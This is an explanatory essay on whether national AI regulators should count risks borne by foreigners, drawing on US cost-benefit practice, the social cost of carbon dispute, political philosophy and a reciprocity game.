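# Whether national AI regulators should weigh risks borne by foreigners

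## What a regulator's mandate is and how AI risk reaches other countries

An AI regulator is a public body that a state empowers to write or enforce rules for the companies that build and use artificial intelligence. It may be a new office or an existing privacy or product safety agency that has taken on AI. Either way, one state funds it, and it answers to that state's legislature and courts. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies frequently deploy AI systems outside the country where they were developed, and the harm may fall in a country that had no part in building or training them.

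Whether a regulator should take that harm into account is a question about its mandate, meaning the purposes and powers the law gives it, including whose interests it must, may or must not consider. "Foreigners" here means people who live outside the regulator's jurisdiction, regardless of citizenship.

### Where a mandate comes from

A regulator's mandate comes from a statute in which the legislature creates an agency or gives it a task. The statement of purpose often indicates whom the law is for. The stated purpose of the US Clean Air Act, for example, is to protect "the Nation's air resources" and the health of the nation's population. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, read that wording as domestic in focus, though they do not claim that it forbids an agency to calculate benefits for the rest of the world. The Obama administration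 thought that such statutes were usually ambiguous and left agencies free to use a domestic or a global measure of benefits. Much of the argument over foreigners concerns cases where the law neither requires nor forbids an agency to consider them.

Executive instructions fill the gap, and they can change quickly. The main one in the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993, requires most agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) explains. Circular A-4, a White House guidance document, sets out the method. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to concentrate on effects on US citizens and residents and report any effects abroad separately. A 2023 revision let them include, in some cases, effects on noncitizens living abroad, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final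 Circular A-4*. The Trump administration withdrew the revision almost as soon as it took office in 2025, as Stuart Shapiro recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). The guidance on whose losses agencies could count had changed twice in under two years without a new statute on the point.

A regulator's budget also limits what it can do. An agency may have legal permission to study harm abroad but no staff to do it, and a legislature can forbid spending on a particular activity. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention funds to advocate gun control. The ban did not mention research, but the agency largely stopped funding research on gun deaths for the next two decades.

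Finally, courts and legislatures review what the regulator does. Gayer and Viscusi note that US courts have overturned rules because the agency's economic analysis was deficient. When they wrote, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency that relies on ambiguous wording to count harms to foreigners now faces a greater legal risk. Congress can also cancel a new rule by passing a resolution, which takes effect if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

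### Counting, reach and consultation

People who argue about foreigners and regulation are often arguing about different things. There are three separate questions:

- Whose harm does the regulator count when it decides whether a rule is worth having?
- Whose conduct can it control, by order, inspection or fine?
- Whom does it consult before it decides?

In cost-benefit analysis, a person has standing if the analyst counts that person's gains and losses. In court, standing means the right to sue. Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae's *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (1986) places foreigners among the "problematic cases" and distinguishes taking part in a decision from having one's preferences or welfare counted in it. Most government agencies give analysts only permissive or vague instructions on standing, according to *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2022). Legal Planet's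 *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) treats the choice of whom to count as a policy question that economic method cannot settle, so an agency has to check its choice against its mandate from Congress.

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's power to make or enforce rules about conduct or harm outside its territory. A regulator can count harm to foreigners without having this power. The Obama administration made this point when it defended a global estimate of the damage from carbon emissions. Including Bangladeshi losses in the total did not bind anyone in Bangladesh to US law, and the rule still applied to American power plants. Gayer and Viscusi accept this, but reply that the absence of a legal obstacle is no reason to include foreign benefits. Conversely, a regulator may issue orders to a company overseas solely to protect people at home.

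A regulator can consult foreigners without having to give their interests equal weight. Under the Clean Air Act, when US pollution endangers people in another country, the US authorities may invite that country's representatives to a public hearing, but only if the country gives the United States essentially the same rights. The provision does not require them to give foreign health the same weight as American health. Foreigners have sometimes gained more than a hearing. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees federal environmental reviews, cites a case in which a US court let Canadian parties challenge the adequacy of an American environmental impact statement, though this gave them no guarantee about the decision.

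### How a decision in one country puts people in another at risk

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) defines cross-border AI harms as those whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state's territory. At the small end of the range, Tran places ChatGPT's false statement linking an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal, over which he considered suing OpenAI. At the other end are cyberattacks and military systems that start or escalate a conflict. These harms reach people by at least five routes, and a regulator's options depend on the route.

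The most ordinary way for AI risk to reach another country is through a service sold there. In June 2025 OpenAI, which is based in California, closed the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada after its systems flagged the account for concerning behaviour, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters that Canada's AI minister summoned company officials to Ottawa and demanded new safety measures. OpenAI later wrote to the minister that under its revised rules it would refer such an account to law enforcement. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings, but a company in another country decided when to warn Canadian police. Canadian authorities have also had trouble finding out what happened. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*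 (2026), British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June after the company failed to comply, and issued an order in September, which OpenAI is contesting in court.

A service can also harm people abroad because its developers designed it for a different population. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms that were trained on data from patients in rich countries and misdiagnose patients in poorer ones, whose skin tones and disease patterns were missing from that data.

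Misuse can also harm foreigners who have never used the product. In November 2025 Anthropic, another Californian developer, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. A few of the attempts succeeded. The provider, the attackers and many of the targets were in different countries. The provider's home regulator was best placed to require stronger checks on who was using the tool and for what.

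AI risk can also reach other countries through copies of a model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the leading Chinese models as open-weight and the frontier US models as closed. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent, through a leak or theft. In 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers, appeared on a file-sharing network about a week after release. Once copies exist abroad, no regulator can recall them, so a safety rule has to apply before the weights are published, leaked or stolen.

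Accidents can spread across borders. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a US security firm, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in several countries within hours. That was conventional software, but an AI system that many countries' banks, hospitals or power grids rely on could fail in a similar way. Tran's examples of what might go wrong include hypothetical miscalculations by AI in nuclear command systems.

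The last route is indirect, because a country that lets its developers skip a precaution puts pressure on developers elsewhere to skip it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that move faster. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, the policy made OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what its rivals were willing to release and what the governments regulating them would allow.

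Arun (2024) points out in *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism* that if one state bans an AI product, the company can sell it in a more permissive one, much as US firms have exported pesticides they could not sell at home. A rule that protects residents may therefore leave foreigners no safer, or shift some of the risk onto them.

### Where the developers are

This matters more because very few countries have their own leading AI developers. The web page for Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, lists 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025. The chapter's full text, which uses data from February 2026, gives lower totals of 50 and 30, along with five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts are only a rough guide because Stanford HAI takes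 them from a hand-picked list of significant models. Private investment in AI was even more uneven in 2025, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*.

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so most of the people an American model could harm have no vote over the officials who could require its developer to test, secure or delay it. People outside China likewise have no vote over the officials who could do the same for Chinese models, and people inside China do not choose their government in competitive elections either.

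Their own governments can set conditions on services sold in their territory, as Canada is trying to do. But those conditions do little about an attack from outside or a model copied elsewhere, and Oweke notes that most governments have limited insight into how these systems are developed. International bodies do not currently fill these gaps. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, find that the frameworks now gaining influence, including the EU's AI Act and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, were developed without most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.

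### Weighing harm at home and abroad

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard way for regulators to judge whether a rule is worth having. It lists the rule's expected costs and benefits, puts a money value on each where possible, and compares the two. In the United States, it is normally one of several inputs to a decision. Agencies must also follow their statutes, and they respond to the current administration's priorities.

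The main benefit of a safety rule may be that fewer people die. To put a money value on a lower risk of death, agencies use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure describes what people will pay to reduce small risks, not a price for which anyone would agree to die or a judgement of what a particular person is worth. Richer people can pay more, so figures from richer countries tend to be higher, and an analyst who includes deaths abroad has to decide which country's figure to use.

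A simple test brings foreigners into the calculation. Adopt a safety rule if

H + (w × F) > C

where H is the expected harm that the rule prevents at home, F is the expected harm that it prevents abroad, and C is its cost. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths amounts to five expected deaths. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how much a harm to a foreigner counts relative to the same harm to a resident. At 0 the regulator ignores foreigners, and at 1 it makes no distinction. The choice of w affects the decision only when the harm prevented at home does not justify the cost by itself.

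H includes harm that begins abroad but reaches residents, for instance through trade or shared computer networks. C includes both the expense of complying with the rule and the benefits that the rule delays or prevents. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the legal scholar John McGinnis relies on those lost benefits to argue against current regulation of existential risks from AI. Rules can also hurt foreigners. When the US Environmental Protection Agency restricted asbestos in 1989, it left the costs to foreign countries out of its analysis, and a Canadian mining company objected. To be consistent, a regulator that counts harm prevented abroad should also subtract the losses it causes there, giving them the same weight.

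The harder problem is that nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying a guess at that chance by a very large loss gives an expected loss that is large but no more reliable than the guess. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of cost-benefit analysis, who accepts that "a large margin of safety" makes sense when a risk is potentially catastrophic and its probability is unknown. The test still shows where people disagree, even without reliable numbers.

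Four views of the regulator's task compete:

- Domestic-only counting sets w at 0, so that the regulator considers only gains and losses to the country's own residents.
- The self-interest view also counts only residents, but has the regulator protect foreigners where harm abroad would return home or where other countries would protect its residents in exchange.
- Equal weighting sets w at 1, so that a harm counts the same wherever its victim lives.
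- The no-harm view holds that a state must take due care to keep activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming people in other states, even where a sum of costs and benefits would favour allowing them.

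## The case for counting only a country's own residents

American regulators have counted only domestic effects by default for most of the period since 2003. Defenders of this approach argue that a government serves the people it taxes and governs. The judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1915 that a state deciding how to spend its own money may "consult the welfare of its own citizens rather than that of aliens". *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin 1988) cites this line as the conventional wisdom. Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, used similar language in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, which told agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gases to domestic effects wherever the law allowed, so as to "prioritize the interests of the American people".

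This view is about the regulator's role, and holding it doesn't require thinking that foreigners matter less as human beings. A lawyer who gives a client's money to a needier stranger does wrong, however great the stranger's need, because the lawyer acts for the client. On this view, a regulator likewise acts for a particular public, and people abroad have their own governments to act for them.

### Why fellow residents might come first

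The American philosopher Thomas Nagel offers the best-known argument that people owe equal treatment only to those who share a state with them. He makes it in his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", cited here in its Spanish translation, *El problema de la justicia global* (Nagel, 2015). He begins with Thomas Hobbes's point that fair institutions depend on very large numbers of people following the same rules, and that people can count on one another to do so only where a sovereign enforces the law.

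A state compels its members to obey its rules and also acts in their name, so each of them is both subject to the law and, at least notionally, one of its authors. Someone in that position can reasonably ask why the rules leave them worse off than a neighbour because of something they never chose, such as their parents' wealth. Nagel holds that the demand for equal treatment arises from this relationship and does not apply between people who lack it.

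Nagel's example is immigration law, which can shape the life of a person refused entry as deeply as any domestic law. He argues that because the state does not ask that person to accept the law as their own, it does not have to justify giving their interests less consideration. It is enough that "the policies do not violate their prepolitical human rights" (quoted in Pomona College's lecture notes *Nagel on Global Justice*, 2018). Trade and international bodies do not change his answer, because they lack a state's authority over individuals. By the same reasoning, a US agency that approves an AI model owes no such justification to a user in Kenya, even though the model may affect them. The agency gives orders to American companies on behalf of American voters, and it neither commands that user nor acts in their name.

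The lecturer at Pomona could not see what being responsible for a society's rules has to do with reducing unearned inequality. Two participants in the class asked whether the argument gives people under an authoritarian government a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy, which would be perverse. Nagel's partial reply is that even a colonial government owes its subjects justice, because it claims authority over them and expects them to support its laws. This avoids the perverse result, but it also broadens what it means for a government to act in someone's name, which makes it harder to explain why that idea excludes foreigners who must live with another country's decisions.

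Nagel himself limits the argument in a way that matters more for AI. He holds that a state has a right to be left alone only if it does not harm others. He adds that everyone has basic rights against violence, and that people should rescue those in extreme danger when they can do so without serious sacrifice. His argument therefore applies more to sharing benefits, such as access to a medical model, than to permitting a system that could kill people abroad. A regulator that followed him could disregard foreigners' lost income but would still have to weigh risks to their lives.

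David Miller, a British political theorist, defends a similar priority by appealing to national self-government. In a review of Miller's 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, Akhtar (2009) explains that Miller distinguishes outcome responsibility, which is responsibility for the results of one's own decisions, from remedial responsibility, which is the responsibility to put a bad situation right, whether or not one caused it. Miller thinks nations can bear both, since their members share a public culture and inherit the benefits of what earlier generations did.

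If nations are responsible for their decisions, those that choose well have a claim to the gains. *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008) summarises Miller's argument that global equality would put unacceptable burdens on the most productive communities and weaken every community's incentive to take charge of its own fate. Suppose one government pays to secure its hospitals against AI-assisted attacks and another does not. A foreign regulator that gave everyone equal weight might tighten its rules mainly to protect the second country, and its own residents would pay for a precaution that the second country had declined to take.

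That argument works best when the foreign country had a real choice, and most countries had no say in how American or Chinese companies built their models. Miller also holds that everyone has certain basic rights. A person's own state has the main responsibility for securing them, but some of that responsibility passes to others when the state does not protect them. He says the links that can create remedial responsibility include causing the harm, benefiting from it, and being able to put it right. A state whose companies build a dangerous system and profit from it would have all of these links to the victims. CEME's *And Who is My Neighbour?*, from a British centre for the study of markets and ethics, also rejects the idea that people owe foreigners exactly what they owe compatriots, but it describes universal obligations as mainly duties not to cause harm.

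Akhtar asks why the floor should stop at basic rights if it is based on human need. She also doubts that the members of a nation are like-minded enough to be held responsible for one another's conduct. Even if both objections are sound, Miller's argument would still count against full equal weighting, though it would not justify setting w = 0 for serious harm.

### Goodin's lifeguard

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, gives officials a more practical reason to put their own public first. He assumes that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else and asks how people can best carry them out. If every bather on a crowded beach rushes in to save a drowning swimmer, the bathers will get in each other's way and more people may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospitals likewise assign each patient to a particular doctor, because patients would fare worse if every doctor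 split their time among all of them.

Goodin compares states to lifeguards. Each state looks after its own citizens because dividing the work this way serves everybody better than having every state try to help everyone at once. He accepts that states should put their own citizens first, but regards this priority as "merely an administrative device" for meeting duties that people owe to all.

He rejects the more familiar explanation that a country is a club for mutual benefit. Such a club would have to give full membership to foreign workers who contribute for years, and it would have no reason to support citizens whose severe disabilities prevent them from ever contributing as much as they receive. Countries commonly deny those workers full membership and support those citizens, and most people are glad that disabled citizens are supported.

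Goodin also points out that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own people. When he wrote, US law capped the liability of civilian nuclear operators at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, he argues, international law would not have recognised that cap for Canadian victims. A state can make its citizens bear certain risks for the good of a society that also benefits them, but foreigners get no such benefit. So the special duty to compatriots is mostly a duty to help them, and it gives a state no extra freedom to endanger people elsewhere.

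Goodin accepts that the division of labour justifies putting compatriots first only if everybody has a competent protector. When a state cannot or will not protect its people, he argues, they become the "residual responsibility" of all other states, just as the whole medical staff becomes responsible for a patient if a clerical error leaves that patient without a doctor. He thinks responsibility for protecting people is now assigned so poorly that giving priority to compatriots is often wrong, "perhaps ordinarily" so.

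AI exposes this weakness, because most governments have little control over models built or copied abroad. A small state without its own developers is responsible for protecting its residents but poorly placed to do so. Goodin says the residual duty falls on states as a group, so no particular state has to act, and a regulator might use this to justify doing nothing. But he also describes a simpler case, in which only one bystander can save a swimmer and the general duty becomes that person's own. If only the developer's home government can impose the precaution, the duty seems to fall on that government.

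### The argument from the regulator's job

Many defenders of domestic-only counting would set aside the philosophical dispute and argue from the purpose of a regulator. Residents pay for the agency through taxes and for much of the cost of its rules through prices. If a rule costs residents $100 million, saves them $20 million and saves foreigners $200 million, adopting it amounts to sending aid abroad. Legislatures normally vote on foreign aid, so a regulator that provided it through a safety standard would be spending money that nobody had given it for that purpose.

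Accountability is another reason to count only residents. Residents who think an agency has neglected them can complain to their representatives and vote the government out, but foreigners can do neither. Nobody who answers to foreigners therefore checks whether the agency has judged their interests well. An official responsible for protecting everyone in the world could also justify almost any rule by finding a benefit somewhere, which would make it harder for the legislature to say when the agency had gone too far.

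Another argument is that national regulators are less competent to assess risks to foreigners. A health or product safety agency has records of its own population's injuries, incomes and preferences, but much less information about people elsewhere. Clark distrusts estimates of climate damage partly because it is hard to predict economic growth in every country and the size of the world's population. A regulator trying to estimate deaths from AI misuse in a hundred countries would face similar problems, and would also need to know how well each country could defend itself.

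Finally, an agency that protects foreigners without asking for anything in return may give away something that diplomats could have traded. Presidents and foreign ministers negotiate with other states and can weigh a safety concession against trade or defence. A product regulator sees one issue at a time. (A common reply is that protecting foreigners can itself encourage their governments to reciprocate.)

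These are good reasons for a regulator not to adopt a global mandate on its own authority, but weaker reasons for a legislature never to grant one. Lawmakers who told an agency to count deaths abroad would have authorised the spending, and they could set its limits and fund the expertise. The argument about money has a further difficulty in AI, because the leading developers sell worldwide and have foreign shareholders, who would bear part of the cost of a safety rule. A regulator that counted only residents would also have to leave those foreign losses out of C, which would make strict rules look cheaper than in an ordinary cost estimate.

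### The dispute over the price of carbon

American officials have disagreed for more than fifteen years about whether to count harm to foreigners in the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage that one additional ton of carbon dioxide will do. Because emissions mix in the atmosphere, most of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States falls on other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using such estimates after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008, in a case on fuel efficiency standards, that the government could not value the reduction in emissions at zero.

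The 2003 version of Circular A-4 instructed agencies to concentrate on effects on Americans and report effects abroad separately, which suggested using a domestic figure. In 2010 an interagency group under the Obama administration chose a global one. It reasoned that carbon was an unusual case because each country's emissions harm all the others and no country can solve the problem alone. The group estimated that the American share was 7 to 23% of the global damage, but called that range highly speculative.

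Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi objected that the group had departed from normal practice without authority from Congress, and that the change multiplied the benefits of climate rules several times over. They argued that counting global benefits across all policies would shift government resources on a very large scale. Both men also signed "Domestic Duty", a 2016 letter to the journal *Science* by Art Fraas, Randall Lutter and colleagues. "Domestic Duty" made the modest demand that agencies report the benefits to the United States, because Americans were paying for the rules and should be able to see what they were getting. The signatories included John Graham, who had run the White House regulatory office when it issued the 2003 circular.

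President Trump disbanded the interagency group in 2017, and the EPA produced domestic estimates. President Biden re-established the group in 2021 and returned to global values. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 also recommended global values for greenhouse gases, and the EPA published much higher global estimates that year. The table gives values for a metric ton emitted in 2030.

| Estimate | Whose losses | Discount rate | Value per ton |
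|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2010 | World | 2.5% | $50 (2007 dollars) |
| Trump administration, 2019 rule | United States | 3% | $8 (2016 dollars) |
| Trump administration, 2019 rule | United States | 7% | $1 (2016 dollars) |
| Biden administration, 2021 | World | 3% | $62 (2020 dollars) |
| Biden administration, 2021 | World | 2.5% | $89 (2020 dollars) |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2.5% | $140 (2020 dollars) |
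| EPA, 2023 | World | 1.5% | $380 (2020 dollars) |
| Trump administration, 2025 | Domestic only, where the law allows | None set | No standard figure |

Much of the gap between $1 and $380 comes from the discount rate rather than from counting foreigners. The discount rate is the percentage by which analysts reduce future losses for each year they lie ahead. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3% and little more than $1 at 7%. Because carbon dioxide does harm for centuries, the choice of rate greatly changes the estimate.

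Holding the discount rate at 3% isolates the effect of geographic scope. The global figure that the Biden administration reinstated in 2021 was $62 at that rate. The first Trump administration, using similar models and the same rate, had estimated $8 for the United States alone, or about $9 in 2020 dollars. Leaving out foreigners therefore divided the estimate by about seven. Moving from 3% to 7% divided it by roughly eight again, so the two choices mattered about equally.

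The later increase came from new models, a new method of discounting and lower discount rates. The first two raised the estimate at a 2.5% rate from $89 to $140. Counting foreigners' losses did not contribute, because the 2021 and 2023 estimates were both global. Other assumptions can have just as large an effect. In *Social Cost of Carbon*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Gae and Dayaratna (2025) reran one of the models that the Biden administration had adopted. When they stopped counting damage in 2150 instead of 2300, the average estimate at a 2% rate fell from $233 to $81. They conclude that regulators should not use such models at all, whereas Gayer and Viscusi accepted their use but disputed whose losses should be counted.

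### What the courts decided

Courts have ruled on both the global and the domestic approach. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigerators challenged an efficiency standard. They argued that the department had compared global climate benefits with only national costs, under a statute about national energy conservation. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the standard. It accepted the department's explanation that saving energy in the United States has effects worldwide, and noted that the manufacturers had not identified any global costs the department had missed.

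In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal judge in California set aside the Bureau of Land Management's repeal of limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. The Bureau had relied on an estimate of the damage to the United States alone. The judge rejected the repeal partly because that estimate ignored how climate damage abroad would hurt Americans, for example by harming citizens and troops living overseas, damaging American-owned property and disrupting firms' suppliers. Within three months, a federal court in Wyoming struck down most of the original limits, holding that the Bureau had exceeded its authority by regulating air pollution.

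Neither ruling requires agencies to give foreigners' lives any value of their own. *Zero Zone* allowed a global figure that the department had explained. *Bernhardt* rejected a domestic figure that was incomplete even as a measure of harm to Americans, so a better domestic estimate might have survived. The next round of litigation did not settle the matter either. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric to Side Burner*, a law firm's summary, reports that a court in Louisiana blocked the Biden administration's estimates and that a federal appeals court let the administration use them again in 2022. The appeals court found that the states bringing the case had probably not suffered an injury that gave them a right to sue.

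### The reversal of 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order that disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its estimates. Nine days later, the Department of Transportation barred its staff from using them, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon, Reverts to 2003 Circular* (2025). Clark sent memo M-25-27 to all agencies in May.

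The memo told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly required it, to do the minimum, and to look only at domestic effects unless the law demanded more. Clark expected that agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where an appeals court had required an agency to quantify emissions, the agency was to report them without converting the tons into dollars. The memo also raised the possibility of "nonacquiescence", under which an agency declines to treat such a ruling as binding in other cases. Clark justified these limits on the grounds that the dollar figures were too uncertain and would mislead the public when set beside firmer costs.

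The EPA applied the policy within weeks. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the economic analysis for its proposal to repeal carbon limits for power plants emphasized the savings from repeal and put no value on the resulting climate damage. The same administration is in office in late 2026, and its position still appears to be that there is no standard federal figure and that agencies required by statute to consider emissions should, by default, count only effects in the United States.

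This goes well beyond domestic-only counting. A regulator that sets w at 0 should still count all of H, the harm that a rule would prevent at home. The analysis behind the power plant proposal gave no dollar value even to climate damage suffered by Americans. Gayer, Viscusi and the other signatories of the *Science* letter had asked for a domestic number, but in 2025 there was none. The most recent American practice is therefore poor evidence of how well their approach works, although it shows that an administration can say it is putting residents first and still leave some of their losses uncounted.

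M-25-27 covers only greenhouse gases, but the 2003 circular applies to significant rules on any subject. A federal agency that proposed a costly safety rule for AI developers would therefore have to justify it mainly by the harm it would prevent to people in the United States. Unless the statute said otherwise, deaths prevented abroad would not normally count towards the main total, even if they far outnumbered those prevented at home.

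## The case from national self-interest for protecting foreigners

A regulator that counts only residents (w = 0) can still have reasons to prevent harm abroad. One is spillback, where some of that harm reaches residents through trade, disease, conflict, migration or shared computer networks. Another is reciprocity, where other governments may protect the country's residents only if the country protects theirs.

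An agency with a domestic mandate could accept this reasoning without a new mandate from the legislature. Obama administration officials used it to defend a global social cost of carbon. Michael Greenstone, former chief economist of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, called cutting emissions in exchange for Chinese cuts "a classic business deal".

### Sunstein's four arguments

Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations when the Obama administration began work on the social cost of carbon. Sunstein (2022), in *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism*, sets out four arguments for using the global figure:

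- The epistemic argument is that experts know too little about the damage to the United States alone to produce a domestic figure.
- The interconnectedness argument is that climate damage abroad also hurts Americans, including those who live overseas.
- The moral cosmopolitan argument is that the United States has an obligation to take account of the harm it does to people who aren't American.
- The reciprocity argument is that every country loses if they all use domestic figures.

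Foreigners' losses matter in themselves only under the moral argument. The interconnectedness and reciprocity arguments concern benefits to Americans, and the epistemic argument is that the global figure should stand in for a domestic one that nobody can calculate. Sunstein concludes that neither the epistemic argument nor interconnectedness justifies the global figure. He thinks the moral and reciprocity arguments are much stronger, though both face plausible objections.

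The epistemic argument falls short because an agency that is uncertain about the damage to Americans can report a range. The uncertainty gives it no reason to adopt a total that mostly measures foreigners' losses. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, add that the EPA built its global estimates by adding up regional and national ones. Any type of damage missing from the American figure is therefore missing from the global figure too.

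### How much harm comes back

A stronger argument is that harm abroad can affect a country through trade and migration. In *Think Global*, a 2017 article defending the use of a global social cost of carbon, Howard and Schwartz give the example of the 2011 floods in Thailand, then the world's second-largest producer of hard drives. Americans paid more for computers and cameras as a result. They also cite an estimate that a 10% fall in Mexican crop yields could lead 2% of Mexico's population to emigrate, mostly to the United States. The models behind the social cost of carbon left out most of these effects because they treated regions as largely isolated.

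But Howard and Schwartz accept that not all climate damage will spill back. Even the roughly eight million Americans living abroad are only about 0.1% of the people outside the United States. Spillback therefore supports a domestic figure higher than the crude ones agencies have used, which is roughly what the court in *California v. Bernhardt* required. It would justify the global total only if nearly all foreign damage eventually reached Americans.

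The same reasoning applies to the test for adopting a rule. If 5% of the harm done abroad returns home, a regulator that cares only about residents should behave as though w were 0.05. For AI, the percentage would vary greatly with the type of harm. If a model helped someone make a contagious pathogen, an outbreak in Brazil could reach Florida within days, so an American agency would have almost as much reason to prevent it as an outbreak in Florida. A diagnostic model that missed cancers in Kenya would do Americans almost no harm. Spillback therefore gives a regulator good reason to consider pandemics, financial crises and attacks on shared software wherever they start, but very little reason to consider ordinary injuries to foreign users.

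### The reciprocity argument as a game

Reciprocity could cover a wider range of harms, because it can apply even when harm to foreigners doesn't spill back into the home country. For example, two countries might each have AI developers who put people in both countries at risk. Each government is considering a safety rule that would cost its own economy $6 billion. The rule would prevent $4 billion of harm at home and $4 billion in the other country.

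A government that counts only its residents will reject the rule, because it costs $6 billion and prevents only $4 billion of harm to them, but a government that gives foreigners equal weight will adopt it, because it prevents $8 billion of harm in total. The table shows the net gain or loss to each country's own residents, in billions of dollars.

| | B counts A's losses and adopts the rule | B counts only its own and does not |
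|---|---|---|
| A counts B's losses and adopts the rule | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| A counts only its own and does not | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

Both countries do better if each counts the other's losses than if neither does, but each has an incentive not to. If B adopts the rule, A gains $4 billion by not adopting it, compared with $2 billion by adopting it. If B doesn't adopt it, A avoids a $2 billion loss by not adopting it either. Two governments that each pursue their own residents' interests will therefore gain nothing, although each could have gained $2 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Sunstein's 2021 draft of *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism* used that name for the reciprocity argument.

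The table also shows a gap in the argument. Every country loses if they all use the domestic figure, but one country does not necessarily gain by switching to the global figure on its own. In the example, A would lose $2 billion. Sunstein, in *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice* (2025), concedes that others may not follow, but thinks the argument succeeds anyway because a country that uses the global figure helps create a norm of using it. Reciprocity is therefore a prediction about how other governments will behave, and it needs evidence.

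### When it pays to go first

In *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2018), the economist Matthew Kotchen works out when a self-interested country should adopt the global value. He starts from the same dilemma and confirms that a country should use its domestic value if it expects no response from others, then changes the assumptions.

If a country believes that each ton of emissions it cuts will lead other countries to cut g tons, it should value a ton at its domestic cost multiplied by (1 + g). Kotchen uses a global cost of $40 a ton, of which the United States bears $4.24. An American government that expected others to cut two tons for each of its own should use a value of about $13. To justify the full $40, it would have to expect them to cut about 8.4 tons for each of its own. In the two-country example, A should go first if it thinks there is a better than even chance that B will adopt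 the rule because A has.

Kotchen's other change is to repeat the choice. Suppose A and B face it every year, and each will cooperate until the other defects, then never again. By defecting, A gains an extra $2 billion this year but loses $2 billion in every later year. Cooperation then pays as long as a dollar next year is worth at least 50 cents today, after allowing for the chance that the countries won't face the choice again. Kotchen shows that cooperation also pays among many countries if they care enough about the future and each gains from the arrangement. This result assumes that every country knows what the others have done, and Kotchen leaves imperfect monitoring to later research.

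Some countries may not gain from protecting foreigners. Kotchen simulated a move from domestic to global values among 15 countries and regions. Emissions fell by 22% and the world as a whole was better off, but China, South Africa and the region he calls Eurasia were worse off. The winners could compensate them and still be better off, so payments between countries may be part of any stable arrangement.

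Kotchen also found that governments would disagree about the value even if they all accepted the principle. Assuming a true global cost of $40, the single value that each would want every country to use ranged from $13 for Eurasia to $91 for India. A country that suffers heavily from climate change and can cut emissions cheaply wants a high value because the value binds other countries too. A majority vote would produce $45, but the highest value that would leave no country worse off than under domestic values was $21.

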